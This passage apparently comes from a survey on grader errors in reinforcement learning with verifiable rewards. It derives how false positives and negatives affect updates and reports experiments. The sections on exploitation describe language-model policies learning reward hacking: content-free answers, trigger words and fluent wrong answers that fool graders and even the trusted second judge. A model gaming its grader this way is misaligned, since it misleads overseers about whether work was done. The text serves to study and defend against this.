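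*CompassVerifier* (2025) likewise combines a benchmark, VerifierBench, with a family of trained graders meant for both evaluation and rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, most of the answers that graders disagreed on in that work were wrong, which suggests that graders lean towards accepting answers. Yan and colleagues noticed the same tendency in larger models.

### Two error rates instead of one accuracy

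Let $T$ be the probability that a grader accepts a correct answer and $F$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The false-negative rate is then $1-T$, and $F$ is the false-positive rate. If a share $q$ of the answers is correct, the grader's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = qT + (1-q)(1-F)$$

so the same grader scores differently on collections with different shares of correct answers. On a balanced collection such as the standard VerifyBench, accuracy equals $(1+T-F)/2$. An accuracy of 95.8% therefore means that $T-F$ is 0.92, and Llama-3.1-8B's 73.1% means 0.46. A grader that rejects everything has $T-F=0$, whatever its accuracy.

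The two rates vary widely between checkers. Gupta and Joshi report measurements on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. $T-F$ is therefore about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the model. By contrast, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

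Published error figures do not always use the same denominator. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) state in the abstract of *TinyV* that over 38% of responses suffer from false negatives, but their analysis counts only answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Of those 226,000 answers, 38.5% were correct. If the answering model was right 80% of the time, a false-negative rate of 16% would be enough to produce that share.

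### What random errors do to the update

Suppose that the grader's errors are random, meaning that it accepts every correct answer with the same probability $T$ and every wrong answer with the same probability $F$, whatever else the answer contains. A policy that is right with probability $q$ then earns an expected reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = Tq + F(1-q) = F + (T-F)\,q$$

Since $T$ and $F$ do not depend on the policy's parameters, differentiating gives

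$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = (T-F)\,\nabla_\theta\, q$$

The constant $F$ drops out, so on average the update points in the same direction as with a perfect grader but is smaller by the factor $T-F$. If $T=F$, the verdicts carry no information. If $T<F$, training makes the policy worse.

If $T=0.9$ and $F=0.1$ and the policy is right 25% of the time, 22.5% of its answers are correct and accepted, and 7.5% are wrong and accepted, so 75% of the accepted answers are correct. When the policy is right only 5% of the time, the figures are 4.5% and 9.5%, so only 32% of the accepted answers are correct.

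Training can still succeed in the second case. The average reward is 0.14. A correct answer receives 0.9 on average, which is 0.76 above that baseline, and a wrong answer receives 0.1, which is 0.04 below it. When the grader accepts a wrong answer, the resulting update makes that answer more likely. But if the errors are random, the grader will reject similar answers nine times out of ten, and those rejections outweigh the occasional acceptance.

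This averaging takes many samples. In a group of eight rollouts from the policy that is right 5% of the time, the grader has a 31% chance of accepting at least one correct answer and a 39% chance of accepting one or more wrong answers and no correct ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend the argument to GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the expected difference between the advantages of a correct and a wrong answer is

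$$\frac{T-F}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}, \qquad s = F + (T-F)\,q$$

where $s$ is the share of answers that the grader accepts. With the rates above, errors reduce this difference from 2.31 to 1.75 when the policy is right 25% of the time, and from 4.59 to 2.31 when it is right 5% of the time. Random errors therefore cost more on hard problems.

Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as $T$ exceeds $F$, errors change the speed of learning but not the final result. This holds only if the policy sometimes produces a correct answer and there is no KL penalty. With the penalty, a weaker reward signal leads to lower final accuracy, even with more training.

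### Experiments with injected errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python problems, using unit tests to get the correct verdicts and then flipping some at random. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with groups of eight for 1,410 steps, five times per setting. Accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

| $T$ | $F$ | $T-F$ | Accuracy after training (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
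| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8 | +8.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6 | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0 | +3.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6 | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −12.6 |

The change has the same sign as $T-F$, as the derivation requires, and its size roughly follows $T-F$ too. A signal of 0.7 produced 73% of the gain from perfect verdicts, and a signal of 0.3 produced 40% or 23%. Accuracy was still rising when the runs ended, so the experiment supports the claim that errors slow learning but doesn't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

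Of the two settings with $T-F=0.3$, the one with only false negatives scores 1.4 points higher. Rad and colleagues connect this gap with their result for late training, but that result implies the opposite, because the remaining error shrinks as $1/t^2$ without false negatives and as $1/t$ with them. Early training offers a better explanation. When the policy solves a problem 13% of the time, the expected difference in advantage in a group of eight is about 0.75 with the false negatives and 0.60 with the false positives. The false positives push most rewards to 1, so a correct answer stands out less.

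Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that training tolerates a high rate of errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and, with probability $p$, inverted all the verdicts in a group. An inversion reverses the sign of every advantage, so the expected advantages shrink by the factor $1-2p$, which again equals $T-F$. With perfect verdicts, the policy's average reward late in training was 0.890 on 90 held-out problems. The reward stayed within one point of this for inversion rates up to 20% and fell by two points at 30%, where the expected signal is 40% of the original. It dropped substantially at rates of 40% and above. These estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% interval for the change in reward runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

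Inverting whole groups is also unusually harmless, because at an error rate of 10%, nine groups in ten stay entirely correct. If the grader instead errs independently on each answer at the same rate, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one wrong verdict. When Plesner and colleagues tried independent errors, the final reward was 0.863, compared with 0.883 for inverted groups and 0.884 without errors, though they ran this test only twice. The difference was larger for a second model, GLM4 9B, at 0.835 against 0.895 in a single run with independent errors. The errors of real checkers probably fall between independent errors and whole-group inversion. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight rollouts for the same problem, though part of that correlation may reflect the problem's difficulty.

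The errors never affected the −0.25 penalty for a missing code block. Early responses often ran out of space before producing any code, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish in the required format.

Other models and settings tolerate fewer errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when they flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards for 30%. In another study, researchers flipped rewards independently, with a KL penalty and no limit on how far each update could move the policy. Scores fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The derivation describes the average update, and an unstable training run can fail before its updates average out.

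A result from Qwen2.5-Math-7B seems to contradict the derivation. Random rewards, for which $T=F$, raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gain largely vanished on a newer competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen had probably seen the test problems during its original training, since it could complete 54.6% of them when given the first 60% of the text. Researchers have also suggested that clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of updates, strengthens habits the model already has. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open, but an improvement on an old benchmark is clearly weak evidence that a grader works.

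### False negatives in practice

Xu and colleagues studied the errors that a rule-based checker makes on its own. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 hard mathematics problems and had two language models re-examine the answers the rules rejected. They counted a rejection as false only if both models considered the answer correct. In a manual check of 200 such answers from their earlier audit, 199 were correct.

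False negatives affected about 20% of rollouts during training. Early on, the rules rejected all eight rollouts for half the problems, whereas the language models rejected all eight for only 35%. The policy had therefore solved another 15% of the problems at least once but learned nothing from them. By the end of training, 46.7% of the problems had produced at least one correct answer that was rejected.

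This agrees with the derivation in that a lower $T$ weakens the signal, but the errors were not random. They were most often caused by words in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation. If a checker always rejects the correct answer to a problem in the form the policy uses, $T$ is 0 for that problem and more sampling does not help. That may be why Gupta and Joshi list both slower learning and lower final accuracy among the effects.

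Xu and colleagues propose TinyV, a 1.5B grader that re-examines only the answers the rules reject. According to Gupta and Joshi, it adds 2.6 to 2.8 points and makes each training step take 6% longer, but nobody has reported its false-positive rate. Huang and colleagues' similar combination of rules and a grader gained 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

A large gain in a grader's measured accuracy can produce only a small gain in training. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, used as a reward, improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points, although it was 41 points more accurate on the new benchmarks. Most of that lead comes from question types that Math-Verify was not built for, and the lead on mathematics is about eight points. A policy can also learn to write its answers in the form that the rules recognise, which removes false negatives without a better checker.

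Cai and colleagues correct the update instead of the checker. If a trainer knows both error rates, the adjusted reward

$$\hat r = \frac{r-F}{T-F}$$

averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. With $T=0.9$ and $F=0.1$, an accepted answer earns 1.125 and a rejected one −0.125. The adjustment makes the reward noisier as $T-F$ approaches zero. GRPO's normalisation would cancel it completely, since subtracting a constant and rescaling leave the advantages unchanged, so the correction has to come after that step.

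Gupta and Joshi's other method reweights the update and needs only the false-negative rate, which the trainer can estimate by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small grader. In tests with real checkers, they report that these corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected rule-based reward.

### Wrong reference answers

A more accurate grader does not help when the reference is wrong. It still rejects correct answers, so $T$ is 0 for that problem. $F$ is the share of wrong answers that repeat the reference's mistake. If the policy never makes that mistake, the problem has no effect on training. If the mistake is common, $T-F$ is negative and training reinforces the mistake.

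Such errors are frequent in some collections. Besides the wrong reference solutions in HumanEval, Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found annotation errors in 62% of sampled questions about database queries.

They also describe an experiment that replaced references with the model's own wrong answers, so that the errors were mistakes it tends to make. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were replaced. The 9.8-point drop understates the harm, because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Only rechecking the references helped. The correction that uses the false-negative rate failed even with the true error rates, because it assumes that errors do not depend on the question.

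### Errors that depend on the answer

The derivation holds even if the grader errs often, provided its errors are random. Real graders err more on some types of answer than on others, as VerifyBench shows, and some training results are worse than the grader's accuracy would predict. Gupta and Joshi report that graders with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while graders with 92% or more improved it. On a balanced test, 81% accuracy means a $T-F$ of about 0.62, which should have been ample if the errors had been random.

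Plesner and colleagues saw a similar failure when they replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30B model as the judge, the policy's reward on the real tests peaked at 0.871. With a 4B judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, even as the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct outputs, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite this work as advice to prioritize precision. The revised paper rejects that reading because each judge graded a different policy's outputs, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of accepting wrong outputs from that of rejecting correct ones.

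The error rates can also change during training. The share of wrong answers rejected by one grader that worked without a reference fell from 68% to 17% as the answering model became stronger. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

Average error rates can also hide a kind of wrong answer that earns more reward than a correct one. Suppose again that $T=0.9$ and $F=0.1$, but that one kind of wrong answer, making up 5% of all wrong answers, always passes, while the others pass about 5% of the time. The average false-positive rate is still 0.1 and $T-F$ is still 0.8, but a policy that learns to produce the kind that always passes earns 1 for each such answer, compared with an average of 0.9 for a correct answer.

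## When training exploits a grader's errors

A benchmark tests a grader on a fixed set of answers, but in training the answers change in response to the grader's verdicts. Suppose a policy produces one kind of worthless answer once in a thousand attempts, and the grader always accepts it. On a benchmark of 1,000 such attempts, this error lowers the grader's accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. In training, each of these answers earns a reward, and the next update makes that kind of answer more likely. If every update raises its probability by 5%, it makes up 13% of all answers after 100 updates. Random errors don't grow this way. Exploiting a grader's error like this, also called reward hacking, doesn't require the policy to know anything about the grader.

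Training also involves far more answers than any benchmark. Huang and colleagues used 8,192 responses per step, or about 3.7 million over 450 steps. A weakness in the grader that shows up in one response out of 100,000 would have led to a reward about 37 times by then, even if it never became more common.

### Errors planted in a checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted specific errors in an otherwise perfect checker. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimal numbers. When the checker rejected correct answers in one common format, the policy stopped using that format and ended up about as accurate as one trained with a perfect checker.

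False positives did more lasting damage. In one experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50, it accepted nearly every wrong answer the policy gave, so all rollouts earned the same reward and accuracy stopped improving. In two others, the checker accepted any response that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was a polite opening, and 0.6% when it was the name of a programming language. The policy could put the polite word in front of an ordinary solution, and it mostly kept calculating correctly. The programming language's name led it to write code and invent the output.

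The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. A checker that was too lenient on one side of the correct answer caused a collapse. One that was equally lenient on both sides made more errors as a result but caused only a plateau, probably because the middle of a two-sided range is still the correct answer.

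### A more accurate grader that failed in training

Huang and colleagues observed exploitation without planting any errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, checking answers first with the Math-Verify library and then using a grader for those it rejected. One grader was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on about 20,000 of its own analyses that had reached the same verdict as GPT-4o. Among answers that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the grader accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

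The fine-tuned grader was therefore better by both measures, but it produced worse policies (accuracy in per cent, at each run's best checkpoint):

| Check after the rules | DeepScaleR problems, six mathematics tests | Skywork-OR1 problems, same tests | WebInstruct problems, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| 1.5B model, not fine-tuned | 57.3 | | |
| 1.5B model, fine-tuned | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
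| 1.5B grader of Ma and colleagues | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

Before training, the policy scored 41.0% on the mathematics tests and 36.4% on GPQA-Diamond, so training with the fine-tuned grader did not improve its performance on general science.

A run's best checkpoint doesn't show what happened later in the run. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the policy's responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. With the fine-tuned grader on DeepScaleR, the training reward jumped at around step 450, while GPT-4o's score fell steeply towards the end and test accuracy collapsed. The training reward and GPT-4o's score diverged at step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and after about 200 steps on WebInstruct, where the gap was about 0.2. On DeepScaleR, the two scores stayed close with the rules alone and with the other two graders.

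Most of the exploits were answers without content, some extremely short and others long. In one published example, the grader states in its reasoning that a response containing no number gives the reference value, and then concludes that the response matches the reference. A rule-based check rejected these responses first, but this did not help because rejected responses then went to the grader, which could overrule the check.

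Huang and colleagues also found weaknesses in the version without fine-tuning. When they tested graders on 13 kinds of content-free or manipulative answers, it accepted 12.3% of them on average, compared with 18.8% for the fine-tuned version. They suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit these weaknesses.

### Which weakness the policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give a more precise explanation. A pattern of wrong answer can spread only if the policy produces it and the grader accepts it. Let $p_f$ be the rate at which the starting policy produces pattern $f$, and $F_f$ the rate at which the grader accepts it. The exposure of the pattern is

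$$\text{exposure}_f = p_f \cdot F_f$$

The expected number of times a pattern earns a reward in a training step is the number of responses per step, multiplied by the rate at which responses contain the pattern and the rate at which the grader rewards those responses. Both rates can be measured before training begins.

To test the prediction, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with integer answers for 300 steps of 256 responses each. They used seven graders and tracked 14 patterns of content-free answers. The policy almost never produced these patterns by itself (19 times in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues seeded them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with the patterns, each at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%. Every pattern appeared at every rate across three versions of the policy, so its frequency did not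 depend on how easily it fooled the graders.

A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test responses that contained it and passed the grader despite being wrong had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in 6 and the highest production rate in 2. In 5 runs it had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest production rate.

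Six further runs separated the two rates more sharply. Each policy had only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3.0% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. These are the figures for two of the runs:

| Run | Pattern | Production rate | Acceptance rate | Expected rewards per step | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | yes |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | no |
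| 2 | C | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | yes |
| 2 | D | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | no |

Exposure gave the right pattern in all six runs. Testing only the grader would have wrongly suggested B in the first run, and examining only the policy's output would have wrongly suggested D in the second.

Doubling the expected rewards per step roughly halved the time to exploitation. On the curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted, exploitation starts at about step 140 with two expected rewards per step and at about step 70 with four. In the main runs, no pattern with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step was exploited within the 300 steps.

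The experiments included both versions of the grader that Huang and colleagues had compared. The fine-tuned version was again more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3% for the original. But it accepted two of the content-free patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs. It exploited the original in one run, the only run with that grader in which a pattern's exposure passed the 1.92 level. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists exploitation.

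Exposure describes the starting policy and does not predict what happens after the first exploit. In six runs a second pattern spread later, and each time the grader accepted it more often than the first. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern accepted more often can still earn a positive advantage on average.

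### Why hard problems are more vulnerable

Lyu and colleagues ran each of four graders on two sets of problems. The starting policy had solved the hard ones once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy ones five to seven times. Training exploited the grader's errors on the hard problems in 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, and never on the easy ones.

GRPO's normalisation accounts for much of this, because an accepted response gets a larger advantage when the grader accepts few others in its group. Early in training, the vulnerable graders accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. With groups of eight and the sample standard deviation, this gave an accepted response an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. An accepted content-free answer therefore counted about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy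 one.

The rejections matter as well. If the grader accepts a share $q$ of all responses in a group and accepts a particular pattern at rate $F$, the pattern's average advantage is approximately

$$\frac{F-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

With $F=0.5$, the formula gives +0.75 if $q=0.2$ and −0.31 if $q=0.65$. The same pattern spreads on hard problems but dies out on easy ones, where an ordinary attempt is more likely to earn the reward. Lyu and colleagues found that a score based on this formula distinguished exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did.

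The two sets of problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Still, the finding is awkward for trainers, who often prefer hard problems because a policy has little left to learn from easy ones. Correct answers to hard problems are rare, so exploits can make up a larger share of the answers that get rewarded.

### How far the results extend

The exposure experiments used one small policy, known patterns, integer answers and short runs. The 12 main runs with exploitation also started from only three versions of the policy. Seeding is the largest departure from normal practice, but exploitation can happen without it, since the policy of Huang and colleagues learned its exploits without seeding. Their runs were also much larger, and in 3.7 million responses even a pattern as rare as those in the unseeded 1.5B policy would appear about 400 times. Nobody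 measured exposure in those runs, so we do not know whether it would have predicted the exploit.

Neither study used a KL penalty, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as the standard structural limit on reward hacking. A weak penalty might not have changed much. With Su and colleagues' coefficient, a content-free answer that becomes 5,000 times as likely incurs a penalty of less than 0.1, while its advantage on a hard problem can be 1.7 or more. A stronger penalty would also hold back useful learning.

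### Making the grader harder to exploit

Applying rules before the grader doesn't remove the grader's false positives, but a trainer can add a rule that rejects a known exploit. Lyu and colleagues tried this in four runs, and each time the policy exploited another pattern. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that had originally spread first, exploitation started only 10 and 20 steps later.

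Huang and colleagues recommend classifying graders, which output a verdict without writing any reasoning. Across the 13 kinds of manipulative answers, two versions of one such grader, xVerify, accepted 0.1% and 0.4% on average. The 1.5B grader of Ma and colleagues, which reasons first, accepted 7.7%. A policy trained with the larger version of xVerify showed no sign of exploitation over 550 steps, and the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score. The policy solved 21.7% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 20.4% for the best of the other policies trained on DeepScaleR. That difference is less than half a problem on a 30-problem test, but it suggests that the safer grader did not reduce accuracy.

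Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to influence the verdict. This is plausible, but xVerify also differs from the other graders in its training. Giving a one-word verdict does not by itself protect a grader from being fooled. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested graders on ten content-free answers across five collections of problems. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which gave its verdict directly, accepted them 66.8% of the time.

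Su and colleagues trained their small grader on this model's verdicts. The small grader accepted only 1.1% of the content-free answers, so it did not fully inherit this weakness, although it accepted one of them 11.5% of the time on one collection. Zhao and colleagues reduced the rate further by adding 20,000 examples to the small grader's 160,000 training examples. Each new example contained only the opening sentence of a solution, before any result, and was labeled NO. A 7B grader trained on the combined set accepted 0.1% of the content-free test answers, none of which were among the new examples. Its agreement with human verdicts was almost the same as the original grader's, with a kappa of 0.90 compared with 0.91.

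According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhao and colleagues tested this grader only on fixed answers. The survey also describes how Li, Wu and Liu tested a similar defence in training. They fine-tuned a grader on content-free answers that it had wrongly accepted. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the new grader prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the old one on two datasets. But a fresh search still found answers that the improved graders accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so this kind of defence has to be repeated as new exploits appear.

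Changes to the prompt gave mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues asked for reasoning and took a majority vote over five verdicts, the 72B model's acceptance of content-free answers fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but a 7B model's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt cut the 72B model's rate from 87.6% to zero on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. Graders of general reasoning answers also often need the question. Without it, a grader of the contract answers could not know that the customer is insisting on the marked price.

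### Detecting exploitation during training

A rising training reward looks the same whether the policy is solving more problems or fooling the grader. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which the task requires a 12-digit answer, but the checker tests only the last two digits. A wrong answer that ends in the right two digits earns the same reward as a correct one, so only a separate check of all 12 digits can tell them apart.

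The most reliable way to detect that a model is exploiting a grader's errors is to score its answers with a second checker that doesn't affect the reward. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o for this, and Lyu and colleagues used a rule-based checker that agreed with a manual review on 195 of 200 responses. If the reward rises while the second score stalls or falls, developers can stop training and return to an earlier checkpoint. A constant gap between the two scores is less alarming, since one checker can be stricter than the other.

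Other signs are easier to monitor but less reliable. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their training runs, which used the 72B model as the grader, collapsed. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence from the initial model rose sharply. But response length would not reveal an exploit that uses long meaningless text, and length can also change suddenly for harmless reasons. Reading a sample of rewarded responses reveals content-free answers immediately.

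Fluent wrong answers are harder to notice. Gupta and Joshi cite rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a weak grader scored medical responses. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the responses did not actually meet grew from 39% to 65%. An answer that exploits the grader on the contract question might likewise use all the right legal terms without deciding whether the shop has to sell.

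The second check can fail as well. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies trained against reasoning graders learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger model serving as the trusted judge. It is safer to use a check with different weaknesses, such as human review or rules applied to a subset of problems with numerical answers.

If a trusted check is practical to run, it can also supply part of the reward. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty checker and a perfect one. According to Gupta and Joshi, using the perfect checker at every tenth step was enough that training was only delayed instead of reaching a plateau. Preventing a collapse required the perfect checker at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the word that triggered the error.

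## Why problems without reference answers need another source of reward

Rule-based checkers, graders and likelihood rewards all need a reference answer. Without one, a grader has to decide whether the policy's answer is correct, which for many problems is as hard as solving them. Su and colleagues' 72B grader, for example, could not answer most of the multi-subject questions by itself.

### The same graders with and without references

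Yan and colleagues gave graders the same VerifyBench answers twice, once with the reference and once without. Half of the answers are correct, so each accuracy also gives $T-F$, the difference between the rates at which the grader accepts correct and wrong answers:

| Grader | Accuracy with reference (%) | Accuracy without (%) | $T-F$ with reference | $T-F$ without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 93.8 | 80.2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
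| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 78.9 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0 | 74.4 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1 | 62.1 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3 | 75.0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 64.1 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

The 1.7B model with the reference is slightly more accurate than the 235B model without it. Yan and colleagues also tested six reward models, which score answers without a reference. These only had to score the correct answer to each question above the wrong one, and did so 62% to 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

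A $T-F$ of 0.5 would slow training down without misdirecting it if the errors were random, but errors made without a reference are unlikely to be random. A grader that is wrong about a problem will tend to accept the matching wrong answer in every rollout and reject the correct one, which makes $T-F$ negative for that problem. VerifyBench may also overestimate these graders' accuracy, because its questions come from existing collections with known answers, and unlabelled problems are often harder.

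For long answers, how much grading suffers without a reference depends heavily on the grader. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues found that their graders were too generous without a reference solution and marking scheme. Subtracting the group's average reward would cancel a uniform bias, so for training it matters more whether the grader still ranks the proofs correctly. When the reference solution and marking scheme were removed, the rank correlation between o3's marks and the experts' fell only from 0.50 to 0.44, but DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.43 to 0.10.

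When a problem has no reference answer, a language model acting as the judge can write one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) first asked the judge to solve a mathematics problem before grading an answer to it, but the judge often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. The study therefore had the judge solve the problem without seeing the answer, then put this solution into the grading prompt as the reference.

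This helps only if the judge's solution is right. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that judges became much better at spotting wrong answers when their own solution was correct. When it was wrong, they graded worse because they penalised correct answers that disagreed with it. The quality of the reference can matter more than the strength of the judge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B with good references agreed with human annotators more than GPT-4o did with synthetic ones. If the judge is the policy itself, grading against its own solution amounts to checking whether two of its samples agree.

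Some problems that have a reference answer raise the same difficulty. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that compared 624 answers with references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. When a reference does not settle whether an answer is right, the judge needs facts from elsewhere. Judges also rely on their own knowledge when they should follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that many judges ignored the reference when it conflicted with what they had learned.

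### Where unlabelled problems come from

Besides open research questions, many unlabelled problems come from private data. A hospital or law firm may have thousands of questions in files that it cannot show to outside annotators, and its own experts may not have time to answer them.

The shortage of experts gets worse as models improve. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that reliable labels become harder to obtain as models reach or surpass human expertise in specialised fields. Even experts may then need a model's help to find the errors in an answer, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*.

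Models can also generate unlabelled problems. In R-Zero, one model proposes problems and another solves them. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver is about 50% confident, which favours problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. This method can produce as many problems as the trainer wants, but none of them comes with a checked answer.

### Where the reward can come from instead

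He et al. divide the substitutes into intrinsic and external rewards. An intrinsic reward uses only the policy's own outputs and probabilities. It can measure agreement among several rollouts, for example by majority vote, or the policy's confidence in a single rollout. Neither measure gives the policy new information about the problem.

External rewards use information from outside the policy. Many rely on problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Integrating a function can be difficult, but a program can test a proposed integral numerically at a few points. A computer can also run a program against its tests, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify in seconds a formal proof that took years to find. He et al. expect these rewards to scale better than intrinsic ones because a compiler or proof checker does not become less reliable as the policy improves.

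That reliability covers only what the program checks. Tests can miss a bug, and a proof checker needs a formal proof. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues describe automatically translating ordinary mathematical prose into formal language as brittle and still extremely challenging. No comparable checker exists for a legal argument.

Another external source is text that the trainer holds back. The RPT method hides the next token of an existing document and rewards the policy for predicting it. The RLP method rewards reasoning by how much it helps to predict the next token. The hidden text replaces the reference, as in the likelihood rewards, but nobody had to write it for this purpose. However, the text may contain its author's errors, and the documents may not cover the problems the trainer cares about.

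A model can also judge answers without a reference. A separate, stronger judge may know things that the policy does not. If the policy judges itself, the information again comes from the policy, although it may use its knowledge more reliably when checking an answer than when writing one. He et al. leave general self-judging methods out of their classification, but they count self-verification as external when the task is easy to check. That label is debatable, since the verdict still comes from the policy and can change as the policy is updated.

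### Confidence as a reward

Confidence rewards measure how concentrated the policy's probability distribution is at each token it writes. Negative token entropy is

$$r_{\text{entropy}}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 if the policy is certain of the next token and largest if all tokens are equally likely. Self-certainty instead measures how far each distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$, using the KL divergence:

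$$r_{\text{certainty}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Suppose the policy has a vocabulary of four tokens and gives one token a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. The negative entropy is −0.94 and the self-certainty is 0.43. If the first probability rises to 0.97 and the others fall to 0.01 each, the measures rise to −0.17 and 2.08. Neither formula refers to the correct answer, so a policy that gives high probability to the claim that a shop must sell at the marked price earns a high reward for writing it, whether or not the claim is true.

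A policy can raise its negative entropy reward by adding predictable text, because the reward is an average over tokens. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5, so its reward is −0.5. If the policy then repeats its last sentence for another 300 tokens, those tokens might have an average entropy of only 0.02, because repeated text is easy to predict. The average over all 400 tokens would be 0.14, so the reward would rise to −0.14 even though the answer has not changed.

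A third reward, the probability of the whole response, has the opposite weakness. Like the probability of a long reference, it shrinks with each added token, so the policy gets a higher reward for stating only the answer than for working through the problem.

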